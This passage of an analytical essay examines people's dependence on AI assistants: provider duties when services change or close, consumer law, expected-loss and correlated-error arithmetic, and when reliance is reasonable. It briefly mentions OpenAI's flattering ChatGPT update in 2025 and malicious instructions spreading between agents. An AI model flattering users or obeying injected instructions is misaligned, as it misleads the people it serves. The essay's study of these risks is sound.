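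Suppose the meal planner has no name or personality and just prints a menu and a shopping list. If the company closes it without warning, Lange's contrast implies that the older adult has suffered a disappointment. Manzini and colleagues would conclude that the company failed in its responsibility to limit the harm. Their view fits her case much better, because whether she eats doesn't depend on the software's warmth. Lange's view works better for a user who has plenty of friends and adores an AI companion, since that user may have a complaint but no unmet need.

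The office-suite contrast is also hard to reconcile with the first part of Lange's argument. The adviser's client wants sound financial advice as well as sympathy, and the principle about reliance doesn't mention personal relationships. A company that advertises a meal planner as a way to keep living at home intentionally leads people to expect continued help, and it knows they will rely on this. They have expectations about the company's conduct as well as the software's performance. The older adult can therefore use the first part alone to claim that the company owes her something. Only the second part, about the norms of personal relationships, is specific to companions.

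Need by itself doesn't determine who has to meet it. A visually impaired person needs to get around the city no matter which company wrote the app, and the city council or the health service may have a stronger duty to help than any company. The provider's duty seems to depend largely on whether it invited people to rely on it or knew that they did, as with the duties that Goodin derives from vulnerability. If so, the provider would owe them more when their need is more serious.

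### What the duties could require

Lange proposes that providers give users advance notice of updates that alter a companion's personality, and a period in which to opt out. He also wants providers to help people move elsewhere when a service closes and to let them take their interaction history with them. He would have independent reviewers examine updates that affect established relationships, and would restrict how companies make money from intimate disclosures. Manzini and colleagues ask developers to reduce the harm of discontinuing a service, to involve users in design to learn their needs, and to be competent to meet those needs.

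The right length of notice depends on how long it takes to arrange a fallback. If the visually impaired user faces a year-long waiting list for a human guide programme, two weeks' notice is nearly useless, though it might be ample for the copywriter. Where the provider can't wait a year, help with the transition becomes more important. For the older adult, this might mean a member of staff who rings her, finds a meal delivery service and tells it about her medication.

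Export helps the small-business owner most, because a replacement assistant could start with the owner's records if it can read the file. It does little for a user who misses a companion's manner.

Providers could also keep an old version running for existing users or give them a copy to run themselves. Lange notes that nobody would hold revision power over a companion that runs on the user's own machine and under the user's control. Most dependent users couldn't maintain such a system alone, but a charity might do it for a few hundred of them. Companies often close services because they have run out of money, and a bankrupt company can't maintain software. A duty of continued support would therefore do little for users unless the provider had set money aside or found a successor while it was still solvent.

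Manzini and colleagues think developers who lack the expertise to meet a need should work with people who have it, or not build the product. A company that sells meal plans to people on heart medication, for example, would need pharmacists and dietitians from the start. Following this rule would prevent some accidents and bad decisions, and it would keep people from coming to depend on a product that was never fit for its purpose.

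### What binds providers at the end of 2026

European consumer law contains some of these protections. Under the EU's 2019 directive on digital content and services, a company that makes an ongoing service noticeably worse must generally tell consumers reasonably in advance. They can then end the contract free of charge, unless the company lets them keep the unmodified version at no extra cost. Consumers who leave can usually retrieve content they created, and data protection law gives them a right to a portable copy of much of their personal data. Because these are mostly rights to leave, they help the older adult, who has nowhere else to go, less than the copywriter, who could leave even without them.

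The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers will be liable for defects that cause death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property or the loss of personal files, and victims won't have to prove negligence. Courts deciding whether a product is defective can consider the specific needs of the group it is intended for. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects caused by a later update, or by the lack of a safety update, if these were within their control. A manufacturer can't exclude its liability by contract, so a term telling users not to rely on the output would not be enough to protect it.

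The directive deals with unsafe products, however, and doesn't require anyone to keep supplying a safe one. The older adult may have a strong claim if an update removes the planner's medication check and she falls ill, but she probably has none if the company closes the planner and she slowly loses weight over the winter. A price rise doesn't count as a defect, and the small-business owner couldn't recover lost income under the directive because it doesn't cover purely economic loss.

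American laws on companion chatbots address other dangers. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companion providers to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users, at least every three hours of continuous use, that they are not talking to a human. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires a suicide protocol. It adds protections for children, such as reminders to take a break, and lets people harmed by a violation sue. Both laws may save lives, but neither gives users a right to notice before a provider changes or closes a companion. Reminders that the companion isn't human also don't address Lange's complaint, because he assumes that users already know this.

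In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. It also promises developers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. Preserving the weights makes it possible to bring a model back, but it doesn't give users the right to demand this.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for instance, may not want to learn to write it. When a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude is supposed to provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. If this works, it could reduce Anthropic's power over its users, because a person with other support has less to lose by leaving. But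 the passage guides Claude's behavior in conversation and doesn't commit Anthropic to keeping the price, the model or the service as they are.

Republican political theorists would class all these promises as self-restraint and conclude that they leave the companies' power intact. That seems slightly too strict, because users can cite a public promise when a company breaks it, and the company may be embarrassed. But the embarrassment can be easy to bear. In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever withdrew GPT-4o, and the following January it gave users about two weeks' notice.

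### The case against strong duties

One objection to stronger duties is their cost. Suppose that keeping an old model available costs £50,000 a month. With 10,000 users, that is £5 each. Once all but 100 have moved to something better, it is £500 each, and those 100 may well be the people who find it hardest to move. A large company could absorb the expense, but a small one might have to raise prices for everybody or close. If small providers closed, people would have fewer alternatives and would depend even more on the remaining companies.

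Mandatory notice could also delay urgent repairs. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed its flattering ChatGPT update within days. If the law had required a month's notice before any change of personality, users would have had a month's warning of the update, but they would also have had to put up with the flattery for a month. An exception for safety fixes would avoid this delay, but a company could then describe almost any unpopular change as a safety fix. An independent reviewer could limit this without slowing repairs by examining the company's decision after the change is made.

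Perhaps the most serious worry is that providers would avoid the people the duties are meant to protect. If serving a visually impaired user brought years of obligations, a company might drop its navigation feature or declare the product unsuitable for disabled people. Xu and colleagues describe a similar problem with blanket restrictions on emotionally expressive chatbots. Such restrictions take support away from isolated users, some of whom have found that companion chatbots eased suicidal thoughts, and drive others to freely downloadable models that nobody oversees. Duties of continuity would work differently from restrictions on how chatbots talk, but an older adult who couldn't buy a planner covered by those duties might well end up using a free one without that protection.

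Basing the duties on a provider's invitation would reduce this risk, because a company could still offer a general-purpose assistant without guaranteeing that it will meet anyone's basic needs. Some risk would remain, since companies that design specifically for disabled or older people would carry the heaviest burden. Public money may be the fairest way to pay for part of that burden. Few people would expect a wheelchair manufacturer to fund every repair for life, and a society that wants people to be able to live at home has its own reasons to keep their equipment working.

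A provider that wants to give dependent users extra notice has to know who they are. It could work this out from their conversations, but the same analysis would reveal whom it could overcharge. Xu and colleagues add that labelling people as vulnerable can stigmatise them and give others an excuse to overrule what they say they need. Electricity companies in Britain use a simpler method, a register that customers can join if, for example, they use medical equipment at home. The companies warn those customers in advance of planned power cuts. An assistant's provider could offer a similar register through a box to tick. The daughter who set up the assistant could tick it for her father, who thinks his bank pays his bills and so wouldn't tick it himself.

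## Whether the stakes grow as assistants become more capable and widespread

The number of people who would need such a register depends partly on whether dependence on AI is growing. London and Heidari argue that as AI systems become more capable and spread through more of life, people depend on them more, and it becomes more important that the systems work. This doesn't imply that people will come to more harm, because an assistant can matter more to someone while failing them less often.

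### Stakes and risk

The stakes of relying on an assistant are what a person would lose if it failed. The risk is that loss weighted by its probability. Flying has higher stakes than cycling, since a crash can kill everyone on board, but it is far less risky per mile.

A rough formula separates the things that could change as assistants improve:

expected yearly loss = critical tasks × fault rate × share of faults not caught × loss per fault

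The fault rate is the chance that the assistant gets a critical task wrong. Suppose the small-business owner uses an assistant for contracts, invoices and orders. The figures in this table are invented.

| Arrangement | Critical tasks a year | Fault rate | Share not caught | Loss per fault | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early assistant, little used | 20 | 0.01 | 0.2 | £100 | £4 |
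| Capable assistant, heavily used | 400 | 0.001 | 0.8 | £300 | £96 |
| Very reliable assistant, moderately used | 40 | 0.0001 | 0.8 | £300 | £0.96 |

With the early assistant, the owner reads almost everything before sending it and catches four faults in five. The capable assistant makes a tenth as many mistakes per task, but the owner gives it 20 times as many tasks and catches only one fault in five. Each fault that gets through also causes three times the loss, perhaps because customers act on a document before anyone has checked it. The expected loss is therefore 24 times higher.

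The heavy and moderate users catch the same share of faults and lose the same amount from each. The moderate user's expected loss is a hundred times smaller because there are a tenth as many tasks and each is a tenth as likely to go wrong. So risk falls only if fault rates fall faster than everything else grows. For the heavy user's expected loss to return to £4 a year, the assistant would have to fail only once in 24,000 tasks, 240 times less often than the early one.

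The stakes went up in both later cases because an uncaught fault now costs £300 instead of £100. London and Heidari's phrase about the importance of these systems working also has a fairly exact meaning here, which is how much a drop in reliability would cost. If the fault rate rose by one percentage point, the expected loss would rise by £4 for the early user, £96 for the moderate user and £960 for the heavy user. The moderate user has the lowest risk of the three, but the same drop in reliability would add 24 times as much to their expected loss as to the early user's. Step 6 can therefore be true even when expected harm is falling.

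The four numbers probably depend on one another. People check a good assistant less, as blind users did when they came to trust a more accurate app enough to have it read medicine labels to them. Bainbridge observed that reliable automation leaves operators out of practice, so the loss per fault may also rise as faults become rarer. Gabriel and colleagues add that more autonomous assistants have more potential to cause accidents, because they can act on instructions that the user worded badly or the assistant misread. A lower fault rate may therefore raise the other three numbers, though nobody has measured by how much.

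The formula fits wrong outputs better than outages. Everyone notices an outage, so the relevant share is of outages that occur when the user has no fallback ready. An average also doesn't show the size of the worst loss. The older adult could probably manage if faults cost her £1 a day for a year, but losing £365 in one afternoon might leave her unable to buy food.

### Signs of growing dependence

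*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 figure of more than 800 million people using ChatGPT each week. Anthropic reports that people increasingly use assistants for help with relationships, emotions and major life decisions, although practical tasks such as writing code are still the most common use.

These figures measure use, which can be as little as opening ChatGPT once a week to ask a trivial question. To look for dependence, Sharma and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million conversations on Claude's consumer website from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model screened out conversations with little bearing on people's beliefs, values or decisions, such as purely technical work. A second model rated the rest on several scales, including one for reliance. On that scale, "mild" meant habitual checking, or discomfort without the assistant, "moderate" meant difficulty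 functioning without it, and "severe" meant being unable to function without it.

Anthropic reports severe reliance in about 1 in 2,500 conversations, moderate reliance in 1 in 450 to 500, and mild reliance in about 1 in 150. Some people in the severe cases consulted Claude before almost every action, asking, for example, whether to shower or eat first, and worried about reaching their message limit. Most users in the moderate and severe cases had some human support, but it left gaps. In roughly a quarter of these cases, other support was absent or estranged, or the user had rejected it.

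A rate of 1 in 2,500 is low, but for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the figure Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, it would mean 40,000 such conversations daily. The share of users in this position is probably smaller than the share of conversations, because someone who can't decide whether to shower without asking a chatbot will start far more conversations than someone who wants a recipe once a week.

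In another respect, the study must undercount dependence. Its raters saw single conversations and looked for signs of distress or helplessness. The older adult might ask for a shopping list every Friday and never mention that she couldn't eat properly without it. The business owner's requests to fix the booking software might not get past the screening. The study is good evidence that a small number of people rely on Claude in an extreme way, but it provides little evidence about material dependence, where a calm user has lost every alternative.

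It also can't settle whether dependence is growing. Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, Sharma and colleagues instead studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Signs of potential harm to users' judgement became more common over the year and rose sharply around June 2025. A group of risk factors that includes reliance also became more common, but the increase was especially large for another factor in the group, users being in vulnerable circumstances.

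A shift towards riskier topics, such as relationships and health, explains only part of this, because the rates also rose within those topics. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it took months, so it seems unlikely to be the effect of a release alone. People may have become more willing to confide in an assistant, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Another possible explanation complicates using these rates to test step 5. As models improve, they fail at fewer simple requests and get fewer thumbs-down ratings for them, so conversations about personal crises make up more of the rated sample even if their number hasn't changed.

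Organisations can also plan from the start to check less as they gain confidence in a system. Suppose a clinic lets an AI prescribe acne treatments without an appointment. A physician reviews every prescription for the first 500 patients, then only a weekly sample.

This could be a sensible way to begin if the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, so that each mistake does little harm even as more decisions go unchecked. But 500 cases are too few to reveal uncommon errors. If physicians reviewed 500 prescriptions and found nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 170, by the usual 95% standard. That may be fine for acne, but it would be much more worrying if the clinic let the AI prescribe heart drugs.

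Experts disagree about how serious this is. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists in late 2025 to assess 24 risks over the following five years. "Overreliance and unsafe use" ranked 8th when the specialists each picked the three risks that most concerned them, but only 20th by expected severity. Part of the gap may arise because specialists could pick from all 24 risks but rated severity only for those they knew about.

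Saeri and colleagues also suggest that the severity scale may have missed some of what concerned people. This is plausible for overreliance, because the scale covered ten kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy, but not losing the ability to run one's own life. It also measured total harm, with a top level of more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so an older adult who has to move into care because her planner closed would add almost nothing to the total.

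The panel gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of reaching that top level by 2030, even with cost-effective precautions, so a rank of 20th doesn't mean it thought the risk was small. It would be a mistake to treat these figures as forecasts, and Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists in a risk tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than people with a good forecasting record do. The panel's judgements about who is exposed are probably more reliable. It rated health care as highly vulnerable to overreliance, and it put AI users among the groups most vulnerable to nearly every risk.

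### One fault, many users

If nothing else changes, more users means more total harm, but each user's expected loss stays the same. Wider use also raises the chance that a great many people are harmed at once.

Suppose a million people rely on assistants to plan dinner, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, about 1,000 people are affected each day, almost always between 900 and 1,100. If everyone uses one system that fails for all of them at once, the average is still 1,000 a day, but nobody is affected on 999 days out of 1,000 and a million people are affected on the remaining day.

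The older adult's own chance of failure is the same in each of these worlds, but her fallback may depend on which one she lives in. A meal delivery service can take on a few extra customers any evening, but not everyone in the city. The neighbour who would have cooked for her may be struggling with the same outage. So wider use of an assistant can increase the loss from each fault, even for someone whose own habits haven't changed.

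Most real cases lie between complete independence and complete sharing. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, set out the relevant formula for groups of AI agents, and it works equally well for users:

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

N is the number of users, σ² is the variance of one user's outcome, and ρ is the average correlation between any two users. The first term shrinks towards zero as N grows. The second doesn't depend on N, so adding users doesn't reduce it. In the dinner example, the daily number of failures typically varies by about 32 around its average of 1,000 when ρ is zero. If ρ is only 0.1, it varies by about 10,000. Since the number can't fall below zero, most days have few failures and a few days have far more than 1,000.

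Insurers worry about AI failures that affect many customers at once because they would have to pay all the claims at the same time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) distinguishes single points of failure, outside events that hit many AI systems at once, and problems caused by agents interacting. The outside events could include a change in the law, a flaw in the Model Context Protocol (a widely used standard for connecting AI systems to other software), or malicious instructions that spread from one agent to the next.

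Shared faults are at least easier to find. If a meal planner gives a million people the same dangerous recipe, the first few who fall ill can warn the rest, and the provider can fix it for everybody with one change. Checking a weekly sample of prescriptions would probably catch a mistake that the AI makes with every tenth patient, but could easily miss a mistake with one unusual patient. The advantage is greatest when the harm shows quickly. If a meal planner left everyone slightly short of some nutrient, a million people might follow it for years before anyone noticed.

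### Whether different models make the same mistakes

People who use different assistants could still be exposed to the same faults if the underlying models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, where random guessing among the wrong options would give 33%. For 349 models on a second set of questions, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random guessing. The overlap was somewhat greater between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

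*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) more recently found the same pattern. Models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. A person who asked all of them about a tenancy dispute would nearly always see the correct answer but couldn't tell which it was.

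One can estimate how many independent opinions such a group is worth. For n models whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine AI models judging the same items, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, though independent errors would have produced almost no such cases. Copies of one model add even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and together they did no better than one copy alone.

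Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails together. For example, three assistants might face four equally common kinds of question. Only one assistant gets each of the first three kinds wrong, a different one each time, and all three get the fourth kind wrong. Each assistant then fails half the time, and any two fail together a quarter of the time, as they would if their failures were independent. But all three also fail together a quarter of the time, which is twice as often as three independent assistants would.

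Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested, from 21 providers, got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong. That is 5.2%, about two and a half times what the correlations between pairs of models would predict. The exact ratio shouldn't carry much weight, because 17 is a small number and a mistake in the answer key would make every model look wrong at once. On a mixed set of questions, errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same provider (0.53) than between models from different providers (0.46), so switching providers gives less protection against shared errors than one might expect.

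Exam questions differ from everyday tasks such as planning dinner or finding a pharmacy. Ross and colleagues tested models in a setting closer to those where AI systems act, a simulated market in which the models traded. They gave seven models the same 64 situations and compared the part of each model's trading that wasn't a response to the asset being mispriced. Pairs of more capable models were more alike in this part of their trading. Having the same provider made no significant difference, though 21 pairs may be too few to detect a modest effect.

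The AI traders' similarity helped when their shared information was good. As they replaced traders that bought and sold at random, prices followed the asset's true value more closely. Ross and colleagues then gave every AI trader the same false commentary, which claimed that the stated value was 25–30% too high. In a market made up entirely of AI traders, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Ross and colleagues leave open whether the same happens outside finance, but a false story about a food or a medicine could conceivably reach millions of people through assistants that all accept it.

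Better models can produce fewer shared mistakes overall even when their errors overlap more. Suppose two older models are both wrong on 15% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 40% of those, or 6% of all questions. Two newer models might both be wrong on only 3% and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, or 1.8% of all questions. A user would then encounter a shared error less than a third as often. The overlap mainly reduces the value of a second opinion, because another model is likely to repeat the errors that remain.

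### Whether competition makes people less dependent

On Emerson's definition, people are less dependent when they can get the same thing elsewhere, so step 5 might fail if there is enough competition. If dozens of companies offer good assistants, people could rely on assistants all day without depending on any particular one, as the copywriter with two subscriptions already does.

This objection is strong for price rises and simple outages. Someone whose assistant is down needs a rival that is running and good enough. The rival can still translate at the pharmacy counter even if it tends to make the same mistakes. Better models help too, because performance that was the best available last year is cheap or free this year. Competition helps much less with errors that nobody has noticed. The user has no reason to switch, and if she asks a second assistant, it may well agree with the first.

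Even in an outage, other assistants are useful as backups only if they can fail separately. Rival assistants may run in the same data centres and connect to shops and banks through the same software, and on 3 September 2026 three of them were down at the same time, whatever the cause. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says that failures could become more or less correlated, depending on whether developers settle on one preferred provider or spread their work across several, including openly available models. A user choosing between two apps usually can't tell whether both rely on the same provider.

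Stored personal context is harder for competition to overcome, because it builds up after the user has chosen an assistant. The business owner can pick any assistant at first, but three years later a rival also has to make up for everything the current one has learned about the business. Companies may compete fiercely for new users while long-time users find it increasingly hard to leave.

More capable models could also make switching assistants easier. A new assistant might read three years of emails and invoices in an afternoon and work out most of the information the old one had. It couldn't recover what the owner had told only the old assistant unless the provider handed over those conversations. The owner would also have to grant each permission again and find out by trial which details were missing. Whether switching will become easier overall is uncertain, and probably depends more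 on whether providers allow full exports than on how capable the models become.

Step 5 therefore looks right about use but only partly right about dependence. Competition may well make people like the copywriter less dependent even as they use AI more. It could increase or reduce the business owner's dependence. The older adult benefits least from competition, because she would need someone to choose a new planner, set it up and tell it which foods clash with her medication. A spare planner that her daughter has already set up and tested would protect her better than more options in the app store.

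## When a person is better off relying on an assistant

An older adult who can't easily switch meal planners may still be right to rely on the one she has. If she gave it up to avoid its faults, she would lose the freedom to eat well in her own home. This is a serious objection to reading London and Heidari's argument as a warning against depending on assistants.

London and Heidari could agree with the objection, since one of their two definitions of assistance is about improving a person's real freedom, *Q\**. An interaction assists someone in this sense if, for every acceptable way of living she had before, she now has one at least as good on the basic capabilities, and in at least one case she has something better. They add that the most significant benefits lift a person above a minimum she could not previously reach.

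The formula doesn't quite capture that last point. It compares new ways of living with those already in *Q\**, and a person who starts below a minimum has none. Read literally, it implies that nothing could assist her in this way. But London and Heidari also explain that an interaction can improve a set of options by adding to it. On that reading, gaining a first acceptable way of living rightly counts as assistance.

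A device might even supply part of a person's ability to choose. Telakivi and colleagues imagine Mari, whose borderline personality disorder is so severe that she can't make free choices when her emotions take over. They also imagine a smart shirt that helps her control her impulses, which makes her competent to make decisions in that part of her life. If the shirt failed, she would lose some of the capacity she needs to decide what to do about it. Advising Mari to depend on the shirt less could make her less free.

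### Whether a freedom that could vanish counts in full

London and Heidari's model leaves out probabilities, so it counts the older adult's life with the planner in full even if the provider will probably close the service tomorrow. The political philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit modified the capability approach in a way that accounts for this risk. In their book *Disadvantage* (2007), they argue that people need a "genuine opportunity for secure functioning", so insecurity is itself part of being badly off. *On Fertile Functionings* (de-Shalit and Wolff, 2013) points out that Nussbaum adopted the idea under the name "capability security".

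*Disability Among Equals* (Wolff, 2005) discusses an example from Sen. In the Sundarban forest of India and Bangladesh, very poor people collect wild honey to sell, and tigers kill some fifty or more of them every year. Wolff argues that the danger also makes the survivors' lives worse. They could die on any trip, and they are afraid, can't plan far ahead, and have to spend effort protecting themselves. He uses "security" to mean the absence of exceptional risk, so risks that everyone runs don't count.

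Insecurity in one part of life can spread to others. An outage threatens the older adult's meals and, if it lasts, her ability to stay at home. Trying to secure one thing can also endanger another, as when the honey collectors risk their lives to feed their families. Similarly, the older adult has to give a company her medical details to get suitable meals.

Wolff also borrows an example from computing from the philosopher Anita Silvers. When Microsoft moved from DOS to Windows, many visually impaired people who relied on screen readers could not work until compatible ones appeared. Wolff thinks they had been vulnerable to such a change all along, perhaps without noticing.

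Suppose, though, that a honey collector never learns about the tigers and lives to old age. Wolff thinks the risk still made the collector worse off, but concedes that it is hard to find arguments either way.

Herington (2019), in *The Contribution of Security to Well-Being*, imagines three women who have their hearts tested at 30. Ava learns that she has a defect with a 30% chance of killing her in any given year. Bao has the same defect, but the laboratory mixes up the results and tells her she is healthy. Carol is healthy and knows it. All three live outwardly identical lives until they die in a car accident at 40. Herington concludes that only Ava's life went worse because of her risk. She lacked peace of mind, and it was harder for her to make long-term plans rationally, since that requires believing that one will have the means to carry them out. Bao had a 3% chance of surviving those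 ten years, but in his view the risk did not make her life worse, because she neither knew about it nor was harmed by the defect.

Philosophers still disagree about whether a risk of harm is itself a harm. Rowe (2022), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, argues that a risk alone can't interfere with anyone's interests, although imposing it may be wrong. Stefansson (2024), in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that a risk can be a harm if we understand objective probability correctly.

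This disagreement matters less to the older adult's decision than one might expect, because Herington judges lives once they are over and accepts that anyone choosing in advance, as she is, has strong reason to prefer Carol's. If her planner has a 10% chance each year of closing for good, it has a 59% chance of lasting five years. Relying on it is much better than eating badly for five years, but those odds are a poor reason to turn down a residential place that won't come up again. It seems sensible to count her freedom in full for as long as it lasts, and to be wary of any decision that assumes it will last.

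The two views differ on how it affects her to learn that the planner might close. On Herington's view, it makes her life worse in one respect, because she may worry and make fewer plans. On Wolff's view, she was already disadvantaged before anyone told her. The best reason to tell her is practical, since she can't arrange a fallback for a closure she doesn't expect.

### Compared with human help

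A person who turns down an assistant usually has to rely on something else that can fail. A carer who visits five days a week is away on 29% of days, far more than the downtime any big AI provider reports, although the older adult at least knows which days. Carers can also make mistakes or be controlling, and Wolff includes the risk of abuse among the insecurities of people who need them. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (Jang, Carrington and Begel, 2026), a review of 90 papers on the social side of assistive technology, cites research on people with intellectual disabilities and their personal assistants. Having a personal assistant could give people a sense of belonging, but it also left them vulnerable to the assistant's schedule, attitudes and possible departure.

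Blind people who use AI often describe relief at not having to ask others for help. Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026) interviewed 19 blind and low-vision Americans for *More Than Just Access*. Participants reported making fewer routine requests to family and friends and feeling more independent. Some could also keep personal matters from people they knew, but only by sharing that information with a company. One participant was at first wary of photographing things like cards, but said that "convenience kind of wins."

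Dey and colleagues argue that human errors are usually easier to notice and correct than an AI's. A relative who isn't sure what a label says may hesitate, and the blind person can ask them to look again. An AI may give a wrong answer as confidently as a right one. This is plausible, but a relative can also confidently misread a dose, and the interviews did not measure how often either happens.

Participants preferred to get financial, medical and navigation-critical information from a person. People may act differently on a busy day than they say they would in an interview, and the blind participants in the two-week diary study did use their app to confirm doses. Dey and colleagues point out that saving important questions for a person also assumes that users can tell in advance which questions will matter. The researchers chose participants partly for how often they used AI, so the study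 probably missed people who had tried these tools and given up.

Asking for help at work can harm a person's relationships or job prospects, as well as take time. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with 39 blind and low-vision software professionals. One had lost projects many times after telling clients that he was blind. Another called AI "the colleague that doesn't get annoyed at me". But several felt more vulnerable than sighted colleagues because they were less able to spot invented answers. Some had to ask a colleague to check the AI's work, although they had hoped to avoid asking for help.

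A specialist device is another alternative, if the person can afford it. One of the software professionals said that a Braille display, which turns text on a screen into raised dots, cost about $4,000 in Brazil. An AI subscription was much cheaper. Specialist devices can also lose their maker's support, as the Argus II retinal implant did.

Finally, other people can sometimes remove the obstacle. London and Heidari write that it is always an ethical question whether to help someone by adding to their resources, improving their abilities or changing their society. If developers labelled every button so that screen readers could read it aloud, blind programmers would need AI for fewer tasks. Some of the software professionals feared that developers would instead stop trying to make their products accessible, because they would assume AI could do it for them. Each blind programmer might then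 be right to use AI, even though their combined use gave developers an excuse to neglect accessible design, which is the better alternative.

### Protection that becomes control

Older adults describe similar hopes but some different fears. In *We need to avail ourselves of GenAI to enhance knowledge distribution* (2025), many saw AI as a practical aid to safety and independence, and one mentioned falling at home. Another worried that getting comfortable with AI would make vulnerable people less vigilant. *GrandGuard* (2026), which draws on six earlier studies, reports fears about scams and lost privacy, and quotes an older person who wanted AI to "not take advantage of me". According to *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (2025), older adults are increasingly open to AI agents but want to keep control and make their own decisions.

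Safeguards can take some of that control away. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, studied 45 people aged 60 or over with cognitive impairment, interviewing 31 of them and learning about the other 14 from relatives and doctors. Most of the systems the participants used were for health, and many had protective features. Some of these helped people use their own abilities. For example, when one man couldn't find his medicine, the system prompted him to recall whether he had opened a certain drawer, and he gradually remembered.

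Others were harder to live with. A 60-year-old man with mild impairment needed a second person's face scan to change the time of a reminder. Another man, tired of having to consult his family, told the researchers, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity."

London and Heidari set a demanding standard for overriding a competent adult's choice. The person who intervenes must know what the adult would choose by their own values, and the adult must lack a fact that would change their choice. It must be impossible to inform the adult in time, and the intervention must not burden them more than the mistake would. The face scan seems to fail this test, because the system could have explained what moving the reminder would do and let him decide.

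The relatives and doctors were much keener on such checks, partly because the checks made somebody accountable. People with severe impairment rarely seemed to object, but Meng and colleagues warn against taking this as approval. These people may have adapted, relatives may have been operating the system for them, or they may no longer have been able to complain. A man with moderate impairment said he would once have been angry at how little the system told him, but this amount was now "just right for me". A planner with fixed safeguards will therefore probably be too strict for the older adult in the first year of use or too lax in the fifth.

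### Dependence as a normal condition

Many disability scholars object to treating independence as the goal. Jang and colleagues explain that someone who travels "independently" in a power wheelchair depends on paved roads, electricity and people who do repairs. Other people's dependence is easy to overlook because the things they depend on are so common. Xu and colleagues cite the philosopher Eva Kittay, who argues that everyone has depended or will depend on the sustained work of others, and the legal theorist Martha Fineman, who argues that the self-sufficient individual assumed in much legal thinking does not exist. Theorists of relational autonomy add that people learn and continue to govern their own lives through their relationships, so needing help doesn't make someone less autonomous.

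Jang and colleagues propose replacing the question "Can they do it?" with "Do they get to decide?" In one study they cite, wheelchair users sometimes preferred to have a carer do a task because using a device took more effort than it was worth. They were less independent in that task, but by choice. Conversely, suppose a council replaces an older adult's home visits with an app. She now manages without human help, but she didn't choose this arrangement.

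Jang and colleagues would call that second woman dependent, because they use the word for living on terms that others impose. Under the definition based on Emerson's work, what else she could use determines whether she depends on the app. Both the imposed terms and the alternatives matter. Even a woman who freely chose her app would go without dinner if it closed and no other app suited her.

This is a good reason not to count dependence as a failure in itself. London and Heidari's claim about vulnerability still largely holds, since somebody should maintain the lifts because the wheelchair user depends on them. The main difference is that a public authority usually has to keep the roads open, while a company can generally shut down its meal planner.

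### When reliance is reasonable

These arguments suggest four conditions for reasonable reliance:

1. The assistant leaves the person better off than the best alternative really open to them.
2. They could tolerate the worst fault that is at all likely, including one that nobody notices at first.
3. They keep some way of managing if the assistant stops.
4. They would still choose it if they knew how often it fails, who controls it and what they are giving up.

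For the first condition, Wolff's account of genuine opportunity helps to exclude alternatives that are available only in theory. He holds that a person has a genuine opportunity only if it is reasonable to expect them to take the necessary steps, given the burdens on them and on others. A single mother may reasonably refuse a full-time job that would stop her taking her young children to school. Likewise, an older adult who would have to beg a neighbour to cook every night hardly has an alternative to the planner.

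The second condition also requires comparing the assistant's mistakes with those the person makes without it. The older adult already misses foods that clash with her medication, so the risk that the planner will miss one counts against using it only if it would miss them more often or with worse results.

A blind programmer in the software study provides a clear case. Finding a missing bracket in 1,000 lines of code with a screen reader could take him a whole day, while ChatGPT could point to the line at once. If it points to the wrong line, the program still won't run, so he finds out quickly. He can go back to reading the code character by character, and it is hard to think of any fact about ChatGPT that would change his mind. (Asking it to judge whether the code is secure would be riskier, because insecure code often runs perfectly well.)

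The man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide was clearly not better off relying on ChatGPT, if his account of its advice is right. He could have kept eating ordinary salt or asked a doctor, and the worst likely result of the change was poisoning that he might not recognise for months. He is unlikely to have agreed to the change if he had known this. He still met the third condition throughout, because he could have gone back to table salt any day if he had realised he needed to.

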